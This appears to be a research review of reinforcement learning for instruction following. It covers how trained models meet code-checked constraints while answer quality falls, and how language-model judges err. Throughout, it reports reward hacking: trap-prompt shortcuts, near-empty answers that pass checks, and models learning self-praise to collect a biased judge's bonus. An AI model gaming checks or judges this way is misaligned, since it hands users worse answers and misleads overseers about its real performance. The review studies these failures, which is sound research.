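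In a broader test of IFTrain, Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations on about 95,000 prompts with constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. This raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%. They then compared each trained model with its starting point on nine measures from AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and FollowBench, a benchmark that adds constraints one at a time. The trained models did better in only 14 of the 45 comparisons.

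Four of those 14 were on ComplexBench's format score, the measure closest to the training constraints, where four of the five configurations improved. All five got worse on the same benchmark's scores for wording, meaning and usefulness. The results also depended on the model. Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning got worse on all nine measures, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning improved on six, and its overall pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 41.1% to 44.6%. Training on code-checked constraints can therefore teach something more general, at least to a model that reasons before it answers, and larger models might gain more.

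*STAIF* (2026), which describes a method that trains on soft constraints before hard ones, takes a more favourable view of IFBench. It argues that IFBench's constraints differ substantially from those in the method's training data, so gains on most of them are evidence of generalisation, not memorisation. This is compatible with the results above, because a model can generalise from some code-checked constraints to others without getting better at the rest of what people ask for.

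Training on richer criteria may transfer further. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on about 900 single-turn examples, each with criteria written by experts. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of longer conversations, the model's score for retaining earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Its score for obeying system prompts on AdvancedIF rose by 12.4 points. These are the largest gains reported, and AdvancedIF resembles the training data in also using expert-written criteria. Still, they are much larger than any gain Goldstein and colleagues found outside a recipe's own benchmarks.

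### IFBench in late 2026

Scores on IFBench have risen a great deal since its release. In May, Ai2 (2026), which created the benchmark, published scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, recent Gemini models scored 77% to 78%, and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them was near the top of the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. All three were available in June, so no model released after that had taken the lead.

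In Ai2's May article, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained why IFBench had lasted longer than most evaluations in the index, which typically saturate within about six months. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", saying that it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. This explanation is surprising because leading models had recently scored more than 20 points apart on the test.

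Yoon and colleagues wrote in October that Artificial Analysis and several developers' technical reports use IFBench as their only measure of instruction following. But Artificial Analysis' current index combines nine evaluations and does not include IFBench, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm still runs IFBench separately, and IFBench is the only test on the firm's list devoted to instruction following. Other developers report more than one measure. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, gives results on IFEval, IFBench, MultiChallenge and AdvancedIF.

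Training on similar constraints has probably weakened IFBench as a test of generalisation, though it is hard to say by how much. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain alongside it, and the experiments above show that a small model can gain 16 points or more from such data without improving on broader tests. The test constraints and their checkers are also public, so a developer could train on them directly, but it is not known whether any has. The *Rufus-Air* team tracked IFBench during reinforcement learning, and a team that does this can fit its model to the benchmark without training on its prompts, by choosing the data and stopping point that suit the test.

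The differences between model families would also make sense if some developers train for this kind of constraint and others don't. Jackson says instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of work on coding and tool use, which suggests the high-scoring models were trained on it specifically. But this doesn't show that they were trained only on a narrow list of constraints, and a model might score low because it prioritises a good answer over following an odd constraint.

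Better reasoning probably explains part of the rise. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, and it scored 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for Tülu 3 8B, which comes from the same base model. On IFEval the reasoning model scored lower, at 88.2% compared with 92.2%. Its output limit was also about five times as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but planning and counting before answering should help with rules about word lengths and sentence positions.

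The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to write new constraints of similar difficulty, as IFBench did for IFEval, and see whether the leading models' scores drop. Keeping the new constraints private would keep the test useful for longer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out test sets more weight in its index "to prevent gaming".

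## How much answer quality falls, and how the fall is measured

Checkers written in code can't measure how much worse the answers have become, so researchers usually have a language model rate how well each answer serves the request. Another method is to test the trained model on prompts designed to elicit a known shortcut.

### Rating answers with the constraint removed

Pyatkin and colleagues had models answer requests with constraints attached, then removed the constraints and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer served the remaining request. The rating was a whole number from 1 to 10 that took into account helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. In the shop example, GPT-4.1 would see the request for a reply about the late parcel and the forty-word note about some other order, but not the word limit or the required keyword. The note would presumably get a low rating, although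 it passes every check.

On both IFEval and IFBench prompts, GPT-4.1 rated the answers from before IF-RLVR higher, while the trained model met more constraints.

Yoon and colleagues later used the same rating prompt with newer judges. To compare leading models, they averaged the ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different developers. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but not of quirks that all three share.

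Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar panel of three judges on medical and scientific answers and compared each judge with human graders. The judges' agreement with the humans (macro-F1) was 79 to 81 out of 100, about as high as human graders' agreement with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues still treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

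Deleting the constraint from the prompt the judge sees keeps the quality rating separate from compliance, but the judge may then mark an answer down for doing what the user asked. For example, if the user asked for a single sentence, the judge sees a one-sentence reply to an open question and may find it shallow.

### Trap prompts and the hack rate

A low rating shows that an answer is poor but not that the model took a shortcut. Guo and colleagues look for the shortcuts directly with trap prompts, which they call trip wires. Each trap prompt contains a constraint that a model can satisfy cheaply, such as a title in double angle brackets, and comes with a list of text patterns that give the shortcut away, such as a literal `<<title>>`. The lists cover the four kinds of shortcut that Guo and colleagues had observed. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the answer matches at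 least one pattern:

hack rate = (1/|T|) · Σ 1[some pattern in D(p) matches the answer to p]

The sum runs over every prompt p in the set of trap prompts T, and D(p) is the list of patterns for that prompt. The bracket equals 1 if any pattern matches and 0 otherwise, so an answer that takes two shortcuts counts only once. If a model's answers match a pattern on 12 of 50 trap prompts, its hack rate is 24%.

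When code checkers alone supplied the reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate peaked at 65.74%. In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, IntentCheck, which also tests whether an answer serves the request, cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval while its hack rate was high, so the run would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the benchmark.

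The prompts are meant to provoke cheating, so the hack rate doesn't estimate how often a model cheats in ordinary use. It also misses every shortcut that isn't on the lists, so a low rate is weaker evidence than a high one. Running the same prompts on a model before and after training is the most informative use of the rate.

### Why the measures stay out of the reward

Guo and colleagues keep their trap prompts out of training because of Goodhart's law, which also applies to a judge's ratings. The judge overrates some answers, but a model that has never trained against the judge produces those answers only by accident, so a higher rating still usually means a better answer. Once the rating is part of the reward, overrated answers get too high an advantage, and the model learns to write more like them. The judge then overrates a much larger share of the answers, even though it is no more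 likely to misjudge any given one.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run in which a judge scored answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the researchers graded a separate set of answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The stronger judge's score rose and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising.

Yoon and colleagues tried rewarding the quality rating itself. In one run, Tülu 3 8B received extra reward whenever the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a passing answer an above-average rating, using the same rating prompt as the final evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the trained model's answers 5.43, compared with 5.23 for a copy trained with CALIF, a method that needs no judge. But the judge-trained copy scored below the CALIF copy on all nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. It also scored below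 the original model on six of the nine, including ComplexBench's score for usefulness. Results were more mixed for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, where the judge-trained copy beat the original model on five of the nine. These benchmarks also test constraints, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the rating, but the Tülu result is a reason not to rely on a rating that a model has trained on.

Using a different judge for evaluation is not always enough, because the reward may measure the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with an accurate judge and a detailed list of criteria. Judges that used the list preferred the trained model, but judges that simply compared the answers preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria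 that check whether something is present, and had become less accurate and less concise. Code checkers also mostly check whether listed items are present, so a useful measure of quality has to consider the answer as a whole.

### Leading models with and without the constraint

Yoon and colleagues gave leading models the requests from IFBench twice, once alone and once with the constraint attached. All the models got high ratings on the requests alone and lower ratings with the constraint. The ratings fell most for the models that met the most constraints. Weak ability alone doesn't explain the lower ratings, because the same models answered the same requests well without the constraint.

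For example, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question without any constraint, it gave a substantive explanation, which the three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the answer also had to contain exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passes the check, but the judges rated it 2.00. The "No" may be correct, but the user no longer learns why. The model could have met the constraint by writing the explanation without figures and putting the five numbers at the end. The numbers would still have been irrelevant, but the answer would have been far more useful.

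In an earlier comparison of four models, Pyatkin and colleagues found that compliance and quality ratings aligned best in Tülu 3 70B and conflicted most in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

None of this shows that reinforcement learning causes the fall, because the models differ in many other ways. The Olmo 3 family allows a closer comparison, since its developers released checkpoints from after preference tuning and after RLVR, the last stage of training. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later checkpoint met more of IFBench's constraints but got lower quality ratings.

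Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, also report a higher instruction-following score alongside lower answer quality. Between preference tuning and the final model, its IFBench score rose from 36.3% to 39.7%, while its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 69.7% to 59.8%. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, and the length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. However, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covered other tasks besides instruction constraints, and any of them could have contributed to the drop in the AlpacaEval 2 score.

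### Training on constraints alone

Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with IF-RLVR alone, which isolates the effect of the constraints. The configurations were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. Their average IFBench score rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while their average quality rating by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The rating fell in every configuration.

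Yoon and colleagues also sorted the prompts by whether the answer passed the check before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points where both answers passed and 2.05 points where a failing answer became a passing one.

These figures and the overall averages allow a rough estimate of how far ratings fell for the answers that still failed. About 45% of the trained models' answers passed, and these account for only 0.7 to 0.9 points of the total fall of 1.55, however they divide between the two groups. The other 55% account for the rest, so their ratings must have dropped by roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points. The models therefore also wrote worse answers on prompts where this earned them no pass, much as in the run by Goldstein and colleagues.

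Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, such as limits on repetition. The original models had complied least with these, and training raised compliance on them more than on any other type. The answers also became much shorter. Across all of IFBench, Qwen3-1.7B's average answer without reasoning shrank from 485 to 152 tokens, and its rating fell from 3.98 to 2.16.

In one printed example, the user asks what a short Python function does and wants no word repeated more than five times. Before training, the model explained in three sentences that the function builds a configuration class from another function's signature. This answer passed the check and got a rating of 7. After training, the entire answer was "config", which also passed but got a rating of 1.

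Answer quality also falls on requests without such constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues report that the AlpacaEval 2 score of the preference-tuned Tülu 3 8B fell from 33.5% to 21.3% after IF-RLVR. The same model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed much less.

| Test | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
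| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts about as well as before, so the decline seems to be more in how it writes full answers than in its abilities. RLVR does not always cause this loss. In the milder run that produced the official Tülu 3 8B, the AlpacaEval score rose slightly, to 34.5%, though the gain on IFEval was also small.

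Pyatkin and colleagues also applied IF-RLVR directly to the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which then scored 15.3% on GSM8K and 1.1% on AlpacaEval. These scores don't show whether training on constraints damaged the model's mathematics, because there are no scores from before training to compare them with. Pyatkin and colleagues could not evaluate the base model as a chatbot because it had no chat template, the fixed layout that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They attribute the low scores to the lack of any other post-training.

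A base model trained directly with IF-RLVR has learned to predict text and then to satisfy constraints, but it has not been taught to work through a user's problem and state the result in the form a test expects. Its score could therefore be low even if IF-RLVR did no harm, or helped. Testing the base model in the same layout before IF-RLVR, or training a second copy with an unrelated reward, would give better evidence. Tülu 3, which does have a score from before IF-RLVR, lost only 1.1 points on GSM8K.

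### Whether the constraint rules out a good answer

Quality may fall because the constraints themselves make good answers impossible. A model that starts to obey them would then have to write worse answers, and this would not be gaming. One example is the tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Pyatkin and colleagues give another, a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary of a text will almost never have that form.

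Still, a constraint that rules out the best answer usually leaves room for a decent one. For example, the recipe "Whisk yolks with sugar, fold in mascarpone, dip ladyfingers into coffee, layer everything, chill overnight, dust cocoa" never repeats a word, and a cook could use it even though it lacks quantities. The manual check of IFBench's prompts should also have removed most outright conflicts between task and constraint.

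Three of the 58 IFBench constraints tell the model not to answer the request. One says to output only the sentence that states the constraint and ignore all other requests, another to repeat the request with one word changed, and the third to copy a span of words. A judge who sees the request without the constraint will give a very low rating to a response that follows it exactly. IFTrain contains similar copying tasks, so the trained models had practice at them. But if these constraints appear in about 5% of the prompts and the rating on each falls from 5 to 1, they lower the average by about 0.2 points, a small part of the 1.55-point drop that Yoon and colleagues measured.

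A better test uses only the prompts on which the answer passed both before and after training. The original model had already met the constraint on these prompts with a better answer, as in the Python function example. The constraint evidently allowed that level of quality, so the average fall of 1.26 points on these prompts was avoidable.

The 2.05-point fall on the newly passed prompts is harder to interpret, because the earlier answer may have been good only because it ignored the constraint. But some of these losses were clearly avoidable too. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model wrote reasonable definitions without the marks, failed the check and got a 5. The model trained with IF-RLVR wrote the marks and the four names with no definitions, passed, and got a 1. The copy trained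 with CALIF put a definition after each mark, passed, and got a 6.

Across all prompts that CALIF turned from fail to pass, quality fell by only 0.28 points. This suggests that most of the 2.05-point drop was also avoidable, but the two groups of prompts differ. Models trained with CALIF met fewer constraints overall (34.64%), and they may have learned to meet the constraints that interfere least with a good answer.

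A more direct test would be to sample many answers from the original model on each prompt, keep the ones that pass, and rate the best of them. If the best passing answer gets a 7 and the trained model's answer gets a 2, the constraint can't have caused the difference. If no passing answer gets more than a 3, the constraint probably did cause it.

### When a constraint distracts the model

Quality can also fall when a good answer is possible and the model gains nothing from a bad one. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, using problems that a model had already solved in mathematics, code and multi-hop question answering, which requires combining several facts. They derived five constraints from each correct solution, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure, all of which the solution already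 met. They then gave the model the same problem with these constraints added. SustainScore is the percentage of these problems that the model still solved.

Every model lost accuracy under the constraints, even though they came from solutions the model could write. The model's own solution satisfied all of them, so a good answer existed, although a spot check of 200 constraints found five that did not match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average SustainScore of 91.4% and 85.0% on multi-hop questions. GPT-4.1 mini kept only 50.8% of its correct solutions in code, though it scored 90.9% on IFEval.

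In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed a problem about how many crabs three people had in total. The constraints required at least 18 sentences, clear headings and a step-by-step approach, and banned the word "metal". The model correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. It also added a section that checked the individual numbers but not the sum.

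Part of the loss does not come from the constraints. Qi and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to make them as long as the constrained versions without adding any requirement. Six models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of the problems they had solved originally, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with the constraints. Rewording alone lowered the results by a few points, perhaps because the models had solved some of the problems by luck the first time. After subtracting that drop, the constraints account for a loss of about 3 to 8 points, depending on the model.

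In another experiment with up to 16 required keywords, models met more than 94% of the keyword constraints on average but kept only 84% of their correct solutions. A benchmark that checked only the keywords would have missed those errors. But an addition mistake doesn't help a model include a keyword, so the errors are interference rather than reward hacking.

Interference probably explains some of the drop that Yoon and colleagues found when they added constraints to requests for leading models. It is less likely to explain the fall during training, because the model sees the same constraint before and after training, so any initial distraction affects both ratings. Training could make the distraction worse, though. Qi and colleagues found that models directed more attention to the words of the constraint in failed attempts than in successful ones, and a reward that depends only on the constraints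 might strengthen this tendency. They did not test whether it does, and their problems all had answers that a program or a reference solution could check, so how much interference affects open-ended writing is uncertain.

### How far to trust the judges

Apart from the trap prompts and the tests with fixed answers, most of these measurements rely on language models as judges. A judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous has little effect on a comparison, since the same error affects the ratings before and after training. *Rubric Dropout* makes a similar point about scores over a training run, where a constant bias would move the whole curve up or down but could not make it fall while the training reward rises. Biases that change as the answers change, however, can distort the comparison. IF-RLVR makes answers shorter, so a judge that favors long answers regardless of quality would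 exaggerate the harm, and asking about depth in the rating prompt could encourage that preference.

How strongly judges prefer longer answers depends on the judge and on how researchers measure the preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models, including Llama, preferred answers padded with filler, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, every model chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports negligible length bias in all 21 judges it tested on one benchmark of general questions, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks.

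Data from Yoon and colleagues suggest that their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, doesn't reward length in itself. One experimental reward made Qwen3-1.7B write long, repetitive answers, averaging 1,677 tokens compared with 485 before training. The judge rated these 1.91 on average, lower than the short answers from IF-RLVR. It could still favour the longer of two sensible answers.

Judges may also prefer whichever answer they read first. To guard against this in a separate comparison of IF-RLVR with CALIF, Yoon and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol each pair of answers in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer twice. CALIF won 1,065 of the 1,500 pairs, IF-RLVR won 222, and the other 213 counted as ties. This result supports the claim that IF-RLVR's answers are worse than they need to be, but it comes from the same judge that rated the five configurations. Neither Yoon and colleagues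 nor Pyatkin and colleagues report ratings by people.

Yoon and colleagues also used a measure that needs no judge: the probability of each answer under the original model, as a reply to the request alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91 with IF-RLVR. This means the typical probability per token fell from about 22% to 0.3%, so the trained model was writing text that the original would almost never have produced as a reply. The measure doesn't establish whether an answer is good or bad, because a good answer to a strange constraint can be improbable, and the long, repetitive answers had a high average of −0.68.

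## Language-model judges of soft constraints

The judges in the previous section mostly rated finished models. When a prompt contains a soft constraint, the judge's verdict goes into the reward, so the judge's errors affect what the policy learns.

### One verdict, step by step

Suppose the shop employee also asks that the reply not blame the courier. A program can't check this reliably, because blame can be worded in so many ways. So the developer sends a language model a grading prompt containing the employee's message, the reply and the constraints to check. The model writes a verdict in a fixed format, and a program converts it into a number.

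Teams differ in how much they ask the judge to assess in one call. Peng and colleagues ask in a single call whether the answer meets all of a prompt's soft constraints, which yields one score of 0 or 1. They average this score with the result from the code checkers. Mahmoud and colleagues also put all the criteria in one call, but their judge returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn the prompt into a checklist before training, then ask the judge a yes-or-no question about each item.

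Suppose the model replies, "I'm so sorry, Anna. The courier has let you down badly, and we would like to offer you a refund." The reply is short and polite and contains the keyword, but it blames the courier. If the judge fails it, it scores 0.5 under Peng and colleagues' averaging. If the warm apology leads the judge to pass it, it scores 1, the same as a reply that meets every condition. GRPO receives only the score, so nothing later in training corrects the mistake.

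A false pass also changes the advantages of the other replies in the group. Suppose the policy writes eight replies, six of which blame the courier, and the reward is the judge's verdict. With correct verdicts, the two good replies get an advantage of +1.73 each and the six bad ones get −0.58 each. If the judge rejects only one of the six, the seven replies that pass get +0.38 each and the rejected one gets −2.65. Training then reinforces five replies that blame the courier as strongly as the two that don't.

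### Precision and recall of bad answers

To find out how often this happens, researchers compare a judge's verdicts with those of people. Here are made-up counts for 100 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer meets the constraints | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Answer breaks a constraint | 24 | 6 | 30 |

Precision is the share of answers the judge passes that deserve to pass, here 68 / 92 = 74%. Recall of bad answers is the share of bad answers that the judge rejects, here 6 / 30 = 20%.

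A nearly useless judge can still have respectable precision. A judge that passed everything would have a precision of 70% on these answers, because 70 of the 100 are good. Precision also depends on the mix of answers. If the policy started writing 70 bad answers in every 100 and the judge passed good and bad answers at the same rates as before, about 56 bad answers would pass along with 29 good ones, and precision would fall to 34%. Recall, the share of bad answers the judge catches, does not depend on the mix, so it is a better guide to how the judge will perform in training. It can still fall once the policy learns which bad answers get through.

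In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both for several judges. They used 200 prompts, half of them with soft constraints from CFBench, a benchmark based on real-world requests. Three experts labelled the answers. The table gives the results for soft constraints in percent, first with all constraints judged in one call and then with a separate call for each.

| Judge | Precision, together | Precision, separately | Recall, together | Recall, separately |
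|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 88.7 | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2 | 83.9 | 33.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5 | 83.5 | 20.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 | 75.8 | 12.3 | 39.3 |

Qwen3-32B, which Zeng and colleagues also used as the judge in training, caught about a fifth of the bad answers when it judged all the constraints together and just over half when it judged them one at a time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a quarter. Code checkers caught 81.2% of the answers that broke hard constraints, missing a much smaller share than the open models did. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 100 soft-constraint prompts, and fewer bad answers than that if each prompt had one answer. But the gain from judging constraints one at a time is large and appears for all four judges.

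A judge can also be too strict. Dash and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judge answers to prompts with IFEval's constraints. When it judged each answer as a whole, it caught 71% of the bad answers but passed only 55% of the good ones. When it judged one constraint at a time, it caught 71% of the violations and passed 86% of the constraints that the answer met.

Judging each constraint separately seems to have reduced this judge's false rejections without helping it catch more violations, but its rates are per constraint rather than per answer. If errors are independent, a good answer with three constraints passes all three checks about 64% of the time (0.86 cubed), only somewhat better than the 55% for judging the whole answer at once. These were also hard constraints that code could have checked, so the figures may not carry over to tone or style.

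### What the errors do during training

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on VerInstruct, Peng and colleagues' set of 22,000 prompts with hard and soft constraints. One run used only the hard constraints, another used only the soft ones, and a third used both. An answer earned a reward only if it met every constraint in its prompt. The soft-only model earned about 4% more reward during training than the hard-only model but scored about 2% lower on tests.

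Zeng and colleagues conclude that the soft-only model was exploiting its judge. The gap in reward is weak evidence for this, because the two runs used different prompts and checkers. A judge that misses four in five bad answers will also give high rewards from the first step, before the policy has learned to exploit it. Peng and colleagues, who also saw reward grow faster when a judge checked everything, suggest more cautiously that this was "possibly because the LLM verifier is easier to fit or hack".

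To test how much false passes matter, Zeng and colleagues added them on purpose. During hard-only training, they set the reward to 1 with probability p, regardless of the checker's result. Up to p = 10%, the model did no worse overall and improved slightly on IFEval, but its scores fell at higher levels. They also estimated the noise level that would match the errors the judge missed. At matched levels, the hard-only, soft-only and mixed models scored almost the same on IFEval, within 0.5% of one another at p = 50%. They argue from this that reward accuracy matters more than constraint variety.

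Random false passes are less harmful than a judge's, however. If the true reward is r, the expected reward under this noise is

p + (1 − p) · r

On average, a good answer still earns more than a bad one, but the gap is 1 − p instead of 1. The noise slows learning, but the policy can't exploit it, because changing the wording of a bad answer doesn't raise its chance of passing. A judge's errors, by contrast, tend to recur on the same kinds of answer. If a judge passes an answer that mentions the courier because it apologises warmly, it will probably pass similar answers too, and the policy can then learn to apologise warmly instead of leaving the courier out.

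### A judge with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors of this systematic kind. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a bias of the researchers' choosing to an ordinary judge:

biased reward = ordinary judge's score + α · b

A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a particular feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. In the main runs, α was 0.5. The ordinary score is recorded separately, so readers can see when the policy stops improving and starts collecting the bonus.

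Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on VerInstruct and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Hacking began, VerInstruct | Hacking began, HealthBench | IFBench score after VerInstruct run |
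|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | step 116 | step 91 | 27.3 |
| A certain format | step 301 | did not begin | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 | 23.7 |
| Blessings | did not begin | step 68 | not given |

The untrained model scored 31.7% on IFBench. Training with the ordinary judge raised the score slightly, but training with any of the three exploited biases lowered it.

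How long hacking took to begin was related to how often the feature already appeared in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in the others. The ordinary part of the reward therefore discouraged self-praise while the bonus encouraged it, which would explain the late start. The favoured words were about equally common in both groups, and the policy learned to use them much sooner.

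After the start, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct. Qwen3-4B could produce that format only 66% of the time even when asked to, so it was slow to exploit the bonus.

A short run can therefore show no problems even if the judge has a serious weakness. Peng and colleagues usually found their best checkpoints within the first 200 steps, well before either self-praise run went wrong.

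CHERRL's bonus is much cruder than the biases of a real judge. The policy found the features in the same order when Wang and colleagues varied α from 0.3 to 1.0, but the ordinary score also comes from a language model and has its own uninjected biases. Another result is a concern for evaluations that rely on judges. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the model that had learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias.

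### Whether to leave the judge out

A developer could avoid these problems by training on hard constraints alone. In the abstract of *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng and colleagues write that models trained this way "consistently outperform those trained on mixed datasets", but their results support this less than the wording suggests. The table shows the average score over five benchmarks, followed by the score on CFBench alone.

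| Starting model | Hard only, average | Soft only, average | Mixed, average | Hard only, CFBench | Mixed, CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 49 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 57 | 57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 22 | 25 |

Hard-only training had the higher average for two of the four models and mixed training for the other two, and the difference was never more than 0.6 points. On CFBench, which covers soft constraints, mixed training was never worse. Three of the five benchmarks contain only code-checked constraints, so the average also favours a model trained on those. Hard-only training did have a higher average than soft-only training for all four models, with less than a quarter of the data.

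Peng and colleagues had already run a similar comparison on the same prompts, starting from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning only. They switched off parts of the reward and measured the results on IFEval, the last turn of Multi-IF (a multi-turn, multilingual extension of IFEval) and CFBench.

| What the reward covered | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
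| Hard constraints by code, soft by judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Both kinds by judge | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Soft by judge, hard ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Hard by code, soft ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

Here, leaving out the judge hurt performance the most. The model trained with only code-based checks scored lower on CFBench than it had before training. It also had the lowest IFEval score of the four trained models, even though IFEval contains only code-checked constraints. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because 77.7% of the constraints in the training data are soft.

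The two teams' results conflict most on CFBench, where code-only training lowered Peng and colleagues' score by four points but raised Zeng and colleagues' scores by two to five. Zeng and colleagues trained on a subset of the prompts that had only hard constraints. Peng and colleagues may have kept every prompt and simply stopped scoring the soft constraints, in which case the policy could break them without penalty and training would teach it to do so. The starting models also differ. The Qwen and Llama models had already had extensive post-training, so they may have needed less practice with soft constraints. No experiment shows which of these explanations is right.

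A language model also grades CFBench, so some of the gain from training with a judge might come from learning to produce responses that language-model judges score highly. Peng and colleagues used different judges for training (QwQ-32B) and grading (GPT-4o), which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Zeng and colleagues propose high-precision proxy training (HPPT), which keeps some soft constraints instead of training only on hard ones. To prepare the data, they first train briefly on all the prompts and drop those for which no answer earned a reward, since their constraints may be impossible to satisfy. They then allow at most one soft constraint per prompt, so that the judge never has to assess several together.

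With HPPT, the average for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 64.8, and its CFBench score rose to 57. Most of the gain in the average came from filtering the prompts, which alone brought it to 62.7, compared with 57.3 for ordinary mixed training. The limit on soft constraints added another 2.1 points. Each training step for the 32-billion-parameter version took 8.2 minutes instead of 19.6, largely because there was less for the judge to evaluate.

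Zeng and colleagues say the filter makes the reward more accurate, but its gain may come mainly from filling each batch with prompts that produce an update. The filter removes prompts on which every answer earns zero. GRPO learns nothing from these prompts, and removing them cannot remove many false passes. An impossible prompt on which the judge did give a false pass would stay in the training data. The step that addresses the judge's errors directly, the limit of one soft constraint, contributed less.

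They also tested whether HPPT harms other abilities and found that scores in mathematics, knowledge and writing barely changed. They contrast this with the 15.3% on grade-school mathematics that Pyatkin and colleagues reported, but that score came from the base model discussed earlier, while HPPT started from a model already trained as an assistant.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward bad answers if its list of criteria leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues separated judge errors from gaps in the criteria, using medical and scientific questions that each had their own weighted list. Their results may not apply exactly to constraints that users write themselves.

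They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The three-judge panel described earlier served as the reference. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model whose ratings Yoon and colleagues built into a reward, wrongly credited 37.1% and 31.0%.

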